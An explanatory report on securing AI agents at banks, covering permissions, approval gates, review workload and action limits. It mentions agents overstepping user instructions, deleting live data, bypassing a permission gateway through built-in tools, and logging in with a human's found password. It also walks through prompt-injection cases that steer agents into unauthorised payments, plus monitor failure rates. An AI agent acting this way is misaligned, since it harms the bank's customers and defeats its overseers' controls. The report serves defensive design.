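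Disabling an agent after three forbidden requests suits a payment agent better than a security agent. An attacker who can plant text in emails or files might provoke a security agent into making those requests, disabling it just before the real attack. A bank that uses this rule for its defences needs a second agent or an analyst ready to take over.

### The confused deputy

A request can pass every check and still serve an attacker if it comes from a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write in a protected directory. A user told it to put its output in a file that happened to hold the company's billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

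ASD's ACSC applies the idea to an AI agent in another hypothetical case, in which an organisation uses the agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and nobody considered risky. The attacker sends carefully worded requests through the tool, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each action.

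Checking the agent's identity would not have helped here, because the agent is genuine, its credential is valid, and approving payments is its job. Narrower access would have limited the damage, for example if one agent read suppliers' messages and another, with no access to those messages, approved payments. But as long as some agent can approve payments, an attacker has a reason to look for a way to direct it.

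The gateway can also check where the details of a request came from. In the system of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, policy writers mark the user's instructions and certain data fields as trusted, and free text from outside as untrusted. If an account number appears only in a supplier's email, the gateway refuses the payment. If the user also typed the number, the payment can go ahead. A bank could similarly require its security agent to get the name of a machine to disconnect from the monitoring software, not just from the text of a suspicious email. However, some attacks succeeded in the tests because the policy had left a field unlabelled or had not protected the detail that the attacker changed.

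Another defence is to check what the person making the request is allowed to do. ASD's ACSC describes an agent that installs software patches and can write to files across the company's devices. An insider without IT privileges asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Kodathala's gateway would check the insider's permissions instead. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and the gateway refuses any tool call that the user could not authorise. In a comparison on nine reconstructed incidents, the full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked the details of requests but not the user's identity blocked four and missed five, all of which involved impersonation.

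Signed messages do not help if the hidden instructions reach the agent during a legitimate user's request. For example, a finance manager who is allowed to make payments may ask an agent to process an invoice that contains an attacker's text. Security agents add another difficulty because an alert can start one without any user. Their protection has to come mainly from narrow access and checks on the source of each detail.

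### An identity-checking system at a US lender

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe how such controls worked in a live financial system they deployed at an unnamed institution that offers consumer credit in the United States. Outsiders cannot check the figures because the institution's records are confidential, and the authors did not measure how many attacks the system stopped.

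The system performed know-your-customer checks, with which a financial firm verifies who an applicant is. A coordinating agent directed four others, which verified identity documents, fetched credit bureau data, checked the policy on bank transfers and determined whether the applicant needed extra verification. The coordinator then recommended passing the applicant, rejecting them or referring the case to a person. The system followed five control rules:

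1. Every action carries the same case number.
2. An agent may use only the tools and functions that its role and workflow allow.
3. Every action that depends on a company policy uses the version that is approved and in force.
4. The model receives selected fields with personal details removed, and never the original documents.
5. Staff can reconstruct the whole basis of a decision from the case number alone.

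The paper's tool-call algorithm first packages the request with its case number, a digital fingerprint of the data and a reference to the policy that applies. It then checks whether the agent may use this tool and function for this case, whether the data may cross the system's boundary, and whether the policy is current. If any check fails, it logs the refusal and sends the case to a person. Otherwise it logs the call, runs the tool, logs fingerprints of the input and output, and returns the result.

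At first, the agents used service accounts (logins for software) with far more permissions than any one task required. The institution had no process for fitting an account to a single agent's work because its roles were designed for human employees with job descriptions. Access reviews revealed permissions that no role could justify. Nobody had misused them, but this was still a control failure because the institution had to be able to show an auditor that an agent could not have exceeded its task.

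Before it introduced the agents, the institution handled about 100 cases a day using fixed rules and human review, and the median case took roughly two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases were finished the same day. Human reviewers finished the rest within a week, so some of these applicants may have waited longer than before.

The four-in-five figure also leaves out about one in nine applicants, who could not enter the automated process, so only about 71% of all applicants got a same-day result. Because the institution did not run the same agents without the five rules, we cannot tell how much the rules helped or slowed them. The study does show that agents with strict permissions can work much faster than the old process did.

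Guda and colleagues argue that least privilege can increase capacity. If a credit bureau accepts 600 requests an hour and each case needs two, the system can handle at most 300 cases an hour. If an agent makes six requests per case, the limit falls to 100. The argument is sound for tools an agent has no reason to use, because removing access to them prevents wasted calls. But an agent that is allowed to consult the credit bureau can still do so six times when two would be enough, and preventing that requires a separate cap on calls.

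The authors also prove that their final audit check approves a case exactly when it satisfies all five rules. The proof assumes, among other things, that every tool call goes through the controlled path and that the log is complete and cannot be altered. A call by another route may leave no trace, and the check could then approve a case that broke the rules. Kodathala saw calls bypass the gateway in two agent products that kept their own built-in tools for files, web pages and system commands. The model carried out the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never contacted the gateway. Switching off overlapping tools addresses this, but keeping the credentials on the gateway is better because calls by other routes then fail.

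The lender's system also had failures that no permission check would have caught. The compliance team dropped an extra verification step for applicants with high credit scores, but the agent kept applying the old policy because nobody had yet signed off the new one. Internal audit, not the system's own monitoring, discovered the problem. The paper describes the sign-off step both as the cause of the delay and as a remedy adopted after the failure, so the order of events is unclear. Either way, its proposal to send affected cases to a person while a new policy awaits approval is sensible.

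The tools' logs also lacked case numbers, so an auditor could not connect a tool call to the applicant it concerned. The developers had to change and retest every tool. A firm can avoid much of this expense by asking, before it buys an agent, whether its existing tools can log case numbers.

The one in nine applicants remained shut out because the credit product required two working means of contact, such as a mobile number and an email address. These people had only one, often because they had lost access to an old email account. The institution considered a separate route for them but decided it would cost too much. The login requirement, rather than the agents, excluded these applicants, but automation left them with no way to be approved, however creditworthy they were.

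### Banks tighten their own agents' access

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, several large and mid-sized US banks examined whether their own agents could escape similarly. Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that banks had begun to restrict the agents' credentials and system access, and to separate the agents from critical systems. They were also adding agents to the programmes that manage employees' identities and access. According to one source, banks were keeping passwords and records beyond agents' reach and limiting how long agents could work.

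The banks were also studying how to detect an agent that starts using a human employee's credentials. This is useful because an agent that finds an analyst's password in a file could log in as the analyst and get around its own narrow permissions. The banks were also reviewing "kill switches" to disconnect a faulty agent, and testing backup processes for work, such as fraud detection, that would stop when the agent did.

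The report relies on unnamed sources and includes no figures or breakdown of which banks took which steps. Some of the controls already existed, and the banks tested or extended them after July. No bank had suffered an incident of this kind, so these are precautions whose effect nobody has yet measured.

One source said banks were treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits. A month earlier, the FSB had moved away from that comparison by dropping its draft's description of agents as "synthetic employees", CNA reported.

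The disagreement over comparing agents with employees is smaller than it sounds, because the comparison works quite well for managing access. An agent, like an employee, should have its own account, a manager who answers for it and regular reviews of what it can reach, and it should lose its access when its work ends. The banks seem to have borrowed these practices. Even the FSB's draft, which made the comparison, recommended special access management for agents because systems designed for people have limitations.

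The comparison fails when it is used to decide how much access to give an agent. A payments clerk may be able to open thousands of customer records, and the bank relies partly on the clerk's judgement and fear of dismissal to prevent misuse. If an agent inherits the clerk's role, it gets the same access without those restraints. The excess permissions at the US lender arose in much this way, from roles designed for employees. An agent should usually have less access than a person doing the same job, so the FSB was right to drop the phrase.

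### What tighter permissions cost

Stricter permissions stop more attacks but also block some legitimate work. Researchers measure both effects with simulated tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent reads. They count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted and how often it completes the user's task.

Agents without special protection can be highly vulnerable to attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran four language models through 500 attacks each in two agent designs. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time in one design and 79.05% in the other, in which the agent planned its work in advance. The attacks were carefully crafted, so these rates apply to a determined attacker rather than to ordinary use.

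The table shows what happened when researchers added controls. Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. InjecAgent is a similar test. Task completion is measured on tasks without an attack.

| Study and test | Attack success, before and after | Change in task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% to 0% | down 7.2 points |
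| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% to 5.1% | down 3.1 points |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% to 0% | down 5.9 points |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% to 8.6% | down 11.7 points |
| Kodathala, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, AgentDojo banking | 0% to 0% | down 20 points |

The measured losses in task completion are imprecise because they rest on a few failed tasks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks without an attack, so the drop of 7.2 points with GPT-5.4 amounts to seven tasks, and the researchers ran each test only once. Kodathala's drop of 20 points comes from a single legitimate payment, which the gateway blocked because the recipient was new. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their permission rules after reading the task descriptions. A bank cannot foresee everything its staff will ask for, so its rules would probably block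 more legitimate work.

Badly fitted rules can block legitimate work without improving safety. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, a 2025 system in which a language model writes the permission rules for each task. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 78% for their own system, and it let more attacks through. Its rules often allowed only values the model had predicted, such as a particular recipient, and blocked legitimate requests that used other values.

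Stricter controls on the flow of information can greatly reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. *SPA* (2026) tested a system that plans an agent's actions in advance and can also forbid it from using untrusted text in sensitive tool calls. Without this rule, the system let through only four attacks in 949. Adding the rule stopped those four, but task completion fell from 53% to 29%. Many ordinary tasks require an agent to read something in a document and then act on it, which the rule forbids.

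A short calculation shows when such a trade is worthwhile. Let p be the share of tasks that contain an attack, A the reduction in attack success and U the reduction in task completion. If a successful attack costs H and a failed task costs C, tighter permissions pay when

pAH > (1 − p)UC, which is the same as H / C > (1 − p)U / (pA).

If one task in a hundred contains an attack, then on the AgentDojo figures for GPT-5.4, permissions are worth having only if a successful attack costs at least 21 times as much as a failed task. If an attack diverts a $10,000 payment and a failed task costs $40 of an employee's time, the ratio is 250, so the permissions are well worth having. The extra rule in *SPA* would require a ratio of about 5,600, so the bank should leave it out.

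A security agent reads attackers' text all day, so p is much higher. If one task in ten includes an attack, the required ratio with GPT-5.4 falls from 21 to about 2. But a failed task may leave a laptop connected while ransomware spreads, which costs far more than $40. None of these experiments tested an agent whose job is to contain attacks, so a bank would have to measure A and U on its own alerts.

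Newer models may also gain less from tight permissions, because they resist more attacks unaided. In Kodathala's banking test, neither model carried out the attacker's full plan even without the gateway. Between them, they did make seven tool calls that helped the attacker, and the gateway blocked all seven. In a separate test, he ran 15 models through scenarios based on real agent incidents. Fable 5 refused every dangerous request, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made the dangerous tool call at least once in half of the scenarios. The gateway reduced successful attacks to zero for all 15 models, but mainly because its rules denied the person asking access to those tools. This result is a good reason to have such rules, but it is little evidence of how well the gateway stops attacks that use tools the agent is allowed to use.

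A test can also report no successful attacks when some harm has occurred. *NOMOS* (2026) tested rules generated from written policies. In the banking tasks, attacks had succeeded 46.5% of the time with one model and 44.1% with another, and the rules reduced both figures to zero. But some payments that the attackers had requested still went to recipients the customer already knew. The test did not count these as successful attacks because the attacker got no money, even though the customer had paid someone by mistake. Permissions for a security agent have the same gap. If the agent is allowed to isolate the payment server during a real attack, an attacker can fake convincing signs of one and get the agent to stop the bank's payments without breaking any rule.

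## Human approval of individual actions

An approval gate gives an analyst time to examine the evidence before an agent isolates a payment server. The analyst may notice that an attacker has faked the signs of a break-in, which no permission check would catch. The gate helps only if the analyst actually examines the evidence, and recent data suggest that people often don't.

### Approval, veto and later review

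The strictest arrangement requires human approval before every action. The agent proposes an action, and if nobody responds, it does nothing. In its June draft, the FSB considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim.

A bank can instead require approval only for actions above a risk threshold. For example, the agent might disconnect ordinary laptops by itself but need approval for servers. This saves a lot of staff time, but the bank has to classify the actions correctly beforehand. If it classifies a dangerous action as harmless, nobody will review that action until it has caused damage.

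With a time-limited veto, the agent acts unless someone objects before a deadline, so silence counts as consent. A bank's agent might announce, for example, that it will disable an account in five minutes. This arrangement makes sense when staff are watching and inaction is likely to do more harm than a mistake. But if the only analyst on duty at three in the morning is busy with another alert, the veto delays the action by five minutes without anyone reviewing it.

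With review afterwards, the agent's action takes effect at once and a person examines it later. This suits actions that staff can easily undo, such as disconnecting a laptop, but not payments or deletions. Staff can also use it to measure how often the agent is wrong, which requires reviewing only a random sample of actions.

### What the reviewer needs to see

An analyst who receives only the message "Isolate PAY-02?" with yes and no buttons can't make a sensible decision. They need to know which machine PAY-02 is, what will stop working without it, what evidence points to an intruder, how to reverse the isolation and how long the decision can wait. They also need a milder option, such as blocking one suspicious connection.

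The agent's summary of the case can save time, but it can also mislead the analyst. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem in its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier commands in place of the user. This checker sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. When the developers added the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the checker was worse at catching cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions.

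People may respond differently to explanations, and an analyst without a summary would take much longer. A reasonable compromise is to show the original alert first and the agent's summary below it.

An approval must also be specific. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Approving "isolating the infected server" could lead to the same mistake. The approval should cover only the exact action and machine that the analyst saw, and it should expire after a few minutes because the situation may change.

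### When nobody answers

ASD's ACSC recommends that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person whenever the situation is uncertain. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, lists several ways for an agent to fail safely: pausing, returning to a known safe state, handing the work to a person or another process, or ending its work. Claude Code's auto mode uses two of these. After three blocked commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent hands over to the user, or the software shuts it down if there is no user to ask.

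A security agent that stops to wait for approval may leave an intruder free to continue, whereas a programming agent can usually leave code unfinished safely. The bank therefore needs to decide in advance whom the system should call next, after how many minutes, and what smaller step the agent may take in the meantime. For instance, if nobody answers a request to isolate the payment server, the agent might block new internet connections but leave the link to the payment network open.

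### Writing the triggers

CNA reports that, under the FSB's final guidance, the triggers for human approval should depend on risk. Each firm still has to work out which actions are risky. This is fairly easy for payments, where the FSB's draft suggested requiring one or two people to approve any transaction above a certain value. A containment action has no transaction value, so the firm needs another way to rank its risk.

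JPMorgan Chase suggests considering an action's consequences, reversibility and sensitivity, and whether it affects anyone outside the firm. ASD's ACSC uses a similar list and names some actions that should have a checkpoint, including system resets and the deletion of critical records. It accepts the agreement of several agents for actions with moderate stakes, but wants a person to approve high-stakes actions as well. The extra agents may add little if they all run on the same model, since they are then likely to make the same mistakes.

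The Five Eyes agencies also insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. An agent that rates the risk of its own actions could avoid the approval step by rating them as safe. The FSB's draft mentions a trigger that depends partly on the AI, in which a person steps in when the system reports low confidence in its output. The two ideas are compatible if the system's reported confidence can only add approvals to those the designers or operators already require.

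A bank might write the following triggers for its security agent.

| Proposed action | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| List the programs on a machine | The agent | Does not apply |
| Disconnect an office laptop | The agent, with review by an analyst the same day | The laptop stays offline until the review |
| Disable an employee's account | The agent, unless an analyst objects within five minutes | The agent disables the account |
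| Disable an account that software uses | The analyst on duty | The account stays active, and the system calls the duty manager after five minutes |
| Isolate a payment server | One person from security and one from payments | The system calls their deputies after five minutes, and the agent may block new internet connections |
| Delete security logs | The head of security | The logs stay |
| Change its own permissions | Nobody, because the bank forbids it | Does not apply |

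If no one responds to the agent's request to disable an employee's account, the agent disables it, because the employee can manage without it for an hour while an intruder could do a lot of damage with it. If no one responds to a request to disable the overnight payment software's account, the agent leaves it active, because disabling it may mean thousands of people are paid late. Someone from the payments team must approve actions on the payment server because a security analyst may not know what else depends on it.

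The software that applies these triggers should look up each machine's type in the bank's inventory. If a machine is missing from the inventory, the safest rule is to treat it as a payment server until somebody checks.

### How many actions people can review

Suppose the agent proposes 600 actions a day and a person needs four minutes to judge each one. Reviewing all of them takes 40 staff-hours, the full working day of five analysts. If the triggers send only 5% of the actions to a person, reviewing those 30 takes two hours.

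The saving is probably smaller in practice, because the riskiest actions are also the hardest to judge. If each of the 30 takes 20 minutes to review, the total is ten hours. That is still a quarter of the original figure, and the analysts spend the time on the most important decisions.

Triggers based on risk prevent more harm than a random 5% sample, which would contain only about one in 20 of the agent's mistakes and would probably miss the most expensive one. The bank still needs a random sample of the other 570 actions to find out whether it has sorted them correctly.

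Daily averages also understate the workload on the worst nights. If ransomware spreads and the agent proposes to disconnect 60 laptops within ten minutes, a single analyst needs four hours to review the list, and the files on the last laptop will be lost well before the analyst reaches it.

### How well people review

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that warned them of problems and was usually right. When the computer missed a problem, these students noticed it 59% of the time, while students without a computer noticed the same problems 97% of the time.

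Experts are susceptible too. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Even the most experienced radiologists were right only about 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with about 82% when it was correct. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, so experience evidently helps.

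The largest body of data on people approving an agent's actions comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests to run a command or take a similar step. The company had earlier reported 93%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions.

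Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* concludes from the 93% approval rate that human approval is not working as a meaningful safety control. That may be true, but an approval rate cannot prove it. Suppose 12 of the bank's 600 proposed actions are mistakes. A perfect reviewer would reject those 12 and approve the other 588, or 98%. A reviewer who rejected 12 at random would have the same approval rate but would usually let every mistake through.

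Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. This suggests that they probably read the plans. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes requires showing them known mistakes and counting how many they catch. Anthropic had an outside research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

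The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. People had stopped only six of the commands that it allowed.

This is the best direct evidence available, but a bank's analysts may do better than 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command, whereas an analyst who stops a bank's payments by mistake will have to explain it to their manager. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it wants customers to let its agent work for longer without interruption.

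The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since employees get bored too. If five analysts shared all 600 of the agent's proposals, each would review 120 a day, well past the point at which the paid testers caught only one dangerous command in 20. Spreading 30 requests over three shifts would leave about ten per shift. Fewer requests therefore save time and may also improve the decisions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users could choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

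### When a weak check is still worth having

A reviewer who misses most mistakes can still be worth the money if the mistakes are expensive enough. Let w be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake and L the loss if the wrong action goes ahead. The review saves wcL on average. Suppose one proposal in 20 is wrong and the bank's analysts catch mistakes at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, 13.6%. If wrongly disconnecting a laptop loses the bank $500, reviewing each proposed disconnection saves an average of 0.05 × 0.136 × $500, or $3.40. Four minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour costs $4, so the review costs more than it saves, even without counting the harm from waiting.

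For the payment server, where a needless shutdown costs $5 million, the same calculation gives $34,000. The review is clearly worth an analyst's time, but the bank would be unwise to rely on it, because about 86% of the wrong shutdowns would still go through. Two approvers who each independently catch 13.6% of mistakes would together catch about 25%. They will catch fewer if the second sees the first's approval and treats the matter as settled.

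Better reviewers are a more promising remedy than more reviewers. The FSB's draft says that reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggests judging them on the quality of their decisions. An analyst whose manager complains about every delayed action has an incentive to approve everything. The draft and JPMorgan Chase both recommend looking for suspicious patterns, such as an analyst who never rejects an action. As the 98% example shows, though, the bank can use such patterns only to decide where to investigate.

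A bank can measure directly how often its analysts catch mistakes by copying the experiment. It could add one false request a day to each queue, ensure that approving it has no effect, and record whether the analyst rejects it. After a month it would have about 30 results per queue, enough to distinguish a team that catches most mistakes from one that catches almost none. Airports have long tested luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags.

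### When agents work faster than people can watch

Approval gates cover only the actions the bank anticipated, so someone also has to monitor the rest. In its draft, the FSB warns that it becomes impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents. ASD's ACSC adds that agents can outpace human monitoring, so that malicious behaviour or invented facts go unnoticed. If the bank's agent takes 100 steps to investigate each of its 600 daily cases, an analyst who spent ten seconds on each step would need about 167 hours to check one day's 60,000 steps.

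One approach is to have AI do most of the monitoring and alert a person when something looks wrong. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB's draft moves in this direction, and some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Code's checker give some idea of how well this might work. The checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees. At that rate, a bank with 600 harmless actions a day would get two or three false alarms a day. But the checker let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses the developers examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had consented to.

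Banks should be careful about applying the 89% and 13.6% results to security work, where the actions and threats are different. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and the results don't contradict that advice. An automated checker is well suited to reviewing hundreds of routine actions because it isn't subject to fatigue, and using one gives people more time to study the few actions that could stop the bank's payments.

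### Approving rules instead of decisions

The FSB's draft describes a large international bank whose AI systems already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from payments, card transactions and customers' use of its digital services. If one in a thousand led to a decision that took a person four minutes, the bank would need about 670 people working full-time on approvals.

The bank therefore built an agent that looks for new patterns of fraud, assesses how serious each suspicious pattern is, examines the context and drafts a rule for detecting it. The bank puts the rule into use only after the fraud analytics team has reviewed and approved it. A single approval can cover every later payment that fits the pattern.

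The agent has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. According to the draft, it also helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier.

These results are encouraging for the system as a whole, but they do not show how much human approval contributed. The bank did not run a version without approval, and the draft does not report how many proposed rules staff rejected or whether those would have done harm. If staff approved nearly everything, the agent might have achieved the same results alone. The agent's contribution is uncertain too, because fraud losses also depend on what criminals do and on the bank's other defences, such as the thousands of warnings it sends customers each day.

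Approving a rule is also riskier than approving a single decision, because one mistake can affect many payments. An analyst who wrongly blocks a payment affects one customer, but at a bank with five million payments a day, a rule that wrongly stops one in a thousand affects 5,000 payments every day until someone notices. Each rule therefore needs much more than four minutes of review. The team has time for this because there are far fewer rules than payments, and it can test each rule on past transactions before deciding.

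A security team could use the same method for containment. After an attack, the agent might propose a rule that disconnects any branch laptop contacting the server the attackers used. Analysts would study the rule during the day, check how many healthy laptops it would have disconnected last month, and approve or change it. That night, the rule could disconnect laptops within seconds without further approval. During a new kind of attack, the agent would still have to send its most dangerous proposals to whoever is on duty.

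## Narrow deployment by system, action, volume and time

A containment rule that analysts approve in the afternoon may disconnect five laptops that night or five thousand, depending on the agent's deployment scope. The bank first has to decide how wide that scope should be, and engineers then enforce much of it through the checks on each tool call.

### The dimensions of scope

The bank might start its security agent on branch laptops, because technicians can reconnect them easily and a branch can usually manage with one fewer. Listing the machines the agent may touch is safer than listing the machines it may not. If the bank installs a new payment server and forgets to update the list, the agent can isolate that server under a list of forbidden machines but not under a list of permitted ones.

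In increasing order of risk, an agent can read an alert, recommend a step to an analyst, draft a change that takes effect only when someone confirms it, make a change that staff can reverse, or make one they can't, such as deleting a file that has no backup. Drafts are useful when the live system has no undo function. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this approach write staging. The agent writes to a provisional record, and if it is wrong, staff discard it without changing the real record. Even reading carries some risk, because an agent that can see customer records and open web pages could leak a record by including it in the address of a page it requests.

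Volume limits need to account for how many actions could affect one group. Ten laptops an hour is a cautious limit for a head office with 3,000 employees, but it could close a branch that has eight. The bank can also limit the share of any one group that the agent may act on, such as a quarter of a branch's machines. Hindustan Times reports that US banks now limit how much work an agent can do, which reduces both its cost and the damage it could cause.

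Time limits can cover the hours when the agent may act, the length of a single run and the date when the deployment expires. Choosing the hours involves a tradeoff, because a mistaken disconnection at three in the morning interrupts fewer employees but fewer people are there to notice it.

The same agent can have broad permissions in a test network and none in production. This helps only if the two are properly separated, and banks are keeping their test environments isolated from the systems they use for daily business.

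### What an agent can do and how much it does alone

Safin and Balta, of the German research institute fortiss, describe agents on two five-level scales rather than the single scale of autonomy that people often use. Agency is what the system can see and change, and autonomy is how much it does without a person.

| Level | Agency | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works only with the information it receives | A person commands each small task |
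| 2 | Uses safe local tools with no outside access | A person and the agent work back and forth |
| 3 | Reads outside sources but cannot change them | The agent leads the planning and pauses to confirm its direction |
| 4 | Makes changes that are cheap to undo | The agent works alone but waits for approval before important actions |
| 5 | Makes changes that are costly to undo | The agent works alone while a person monitors it and can intervene |

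The bank could introduce its security agent in three stages. In the first stage, the agent reads alerts day and night and writes up each case, but changes nothing. This is agency level 3 and autonomy level 5, a combination that Safin and Balta consider workable even under strict rules. In the second stage, the agent prepares to disconnect branch laptops and waits for an analyst to approve each one, which is level 4 on both scales. In the third stage, it disconnects up to ten branch laptops an hour by itself, so agency stays at 4 and autonomy returns to 5.

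The agent becomes less autonomous between the first stage and the second because it can now do harm. Safin and Balta argue that the two scales are linked in this way. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to correct it, so its designers should restrict it to what the model can do reliably without help.

An agent's agency and autonomy levels can also differ from one action to another. Technicians can reconnect a payment server in minutes, which suggests agency level 4 for disconnecting it. But Safin and Balta consider how hard an action is to undo in practice, and late salaries raise the disconnection to level 5. Even in the third stage, the bank would keep that action at autonomy level 4, with human approval.

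The framework describes a deployment well, but it can't show whether the deployment is safe. Safin and Balta only sketch the link between the scales and give no measurements. Their levels also leave out volume, so an agent that may disconnect one laptop and an agent that may disconnect 4,000 are both at agency level 4.

### How much damage an agent can do before it stops

The bank can estimate the missing quantity with a short formula. If an agent malfunctions, the loss is roughly

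actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until someone stops it.

Suppose a faulty update makes the agent disable healthy employees' accounts at a rate of 20 a minute. Each mistake costs $200 in lost work, and staff take 15 minutes to notice the problem, agree on the cause and stop the agent. The loss is 20 × $200 × 15, or $60,000. If the bank caps the agent at 50 actions, it stops after two and a half minutes and the loss is $10,000, however slowly staff respond. Without a cap, staff would have to stop the agent within two and a half minutes, at any hour, to keep the loss that low.

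A cap that resets by itself is much weaker. If the limit is 50 accounts an hour and nobody notices the fault for eight hours overnight, the agent disables 400 accounts and causes a loss of $80,000, more than the uncapped agent caused in 15 minutes. A person should have to unlock the agent once it has reached the cap.

The formula also treats every mistake as equally harmful, but disabling the fiftieth account may do far more harm than disabling the first if all 50 belong to the call centre.

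A hard cap on an agent's actions can cost a bank money in a real attack. Suppose criminals have stolen 200 employees' passwords, and each account that stays open costs the bank $1,000 on average. If the agent can disable only 50 accounts, the other 150 stay open and cost the bank $150,000. The same cap saves $50,000 in a malfunction, so it saves money overall only if malfunctions are more than three times as common as mass attacks. The bank can avoid most of the loss by having the system alert an analyst, who can raise the cap, when the agent reaches it. The analyst only has to judge whether 50 disabled accounts look like an attack or a fault, and can do that in a few minutes.

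### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of automated actions without an effective cap comes from Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

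While Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to market, and nobody checked. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and it never retested the function. When the market opened, the eighth server kept trading after customers' orders had been filled, turning 212 orders into more than 4 million trades.

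That is about 89,000 trades a minute, with an average loss of roughly $115 each. The loss per action was smaller than in the example of the disabled accounts, but the total was disastrous because trading continued at that rate for 45 minutes.

Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected this limit to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. If these positions had built up evenly, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted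 on them.

While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In the US, the SEC's 2010 market-access rule already required brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset credit and capital limits, and required the chief executive to certify those controls. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. One of its trading groups had an automatic stop for some strategies, but the firm had not put one at the point where orders left its systems.

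### Preset limits in European trading rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which has applied since January 2018, requires a firm to set limits on a trading algorithm before deploying it. These limits cover the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of markets it uses. The firm should set them cautiously and monitor a newly deployed algorithm more closely.

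Most of these limits have a counterpart for a security agent. Instruments correspond to systems, and orders correspond to actions. The limit on positions is the least obvious and perhaps the most useful, because it restricts the accumulated total rather than the rate. A bank could limit its agent to ten disconnections an hour and also to 40 laptops offline at any one time. The limit of 40 would catch a fault that disconnects laptops too slowly to exceed the hourly limit.

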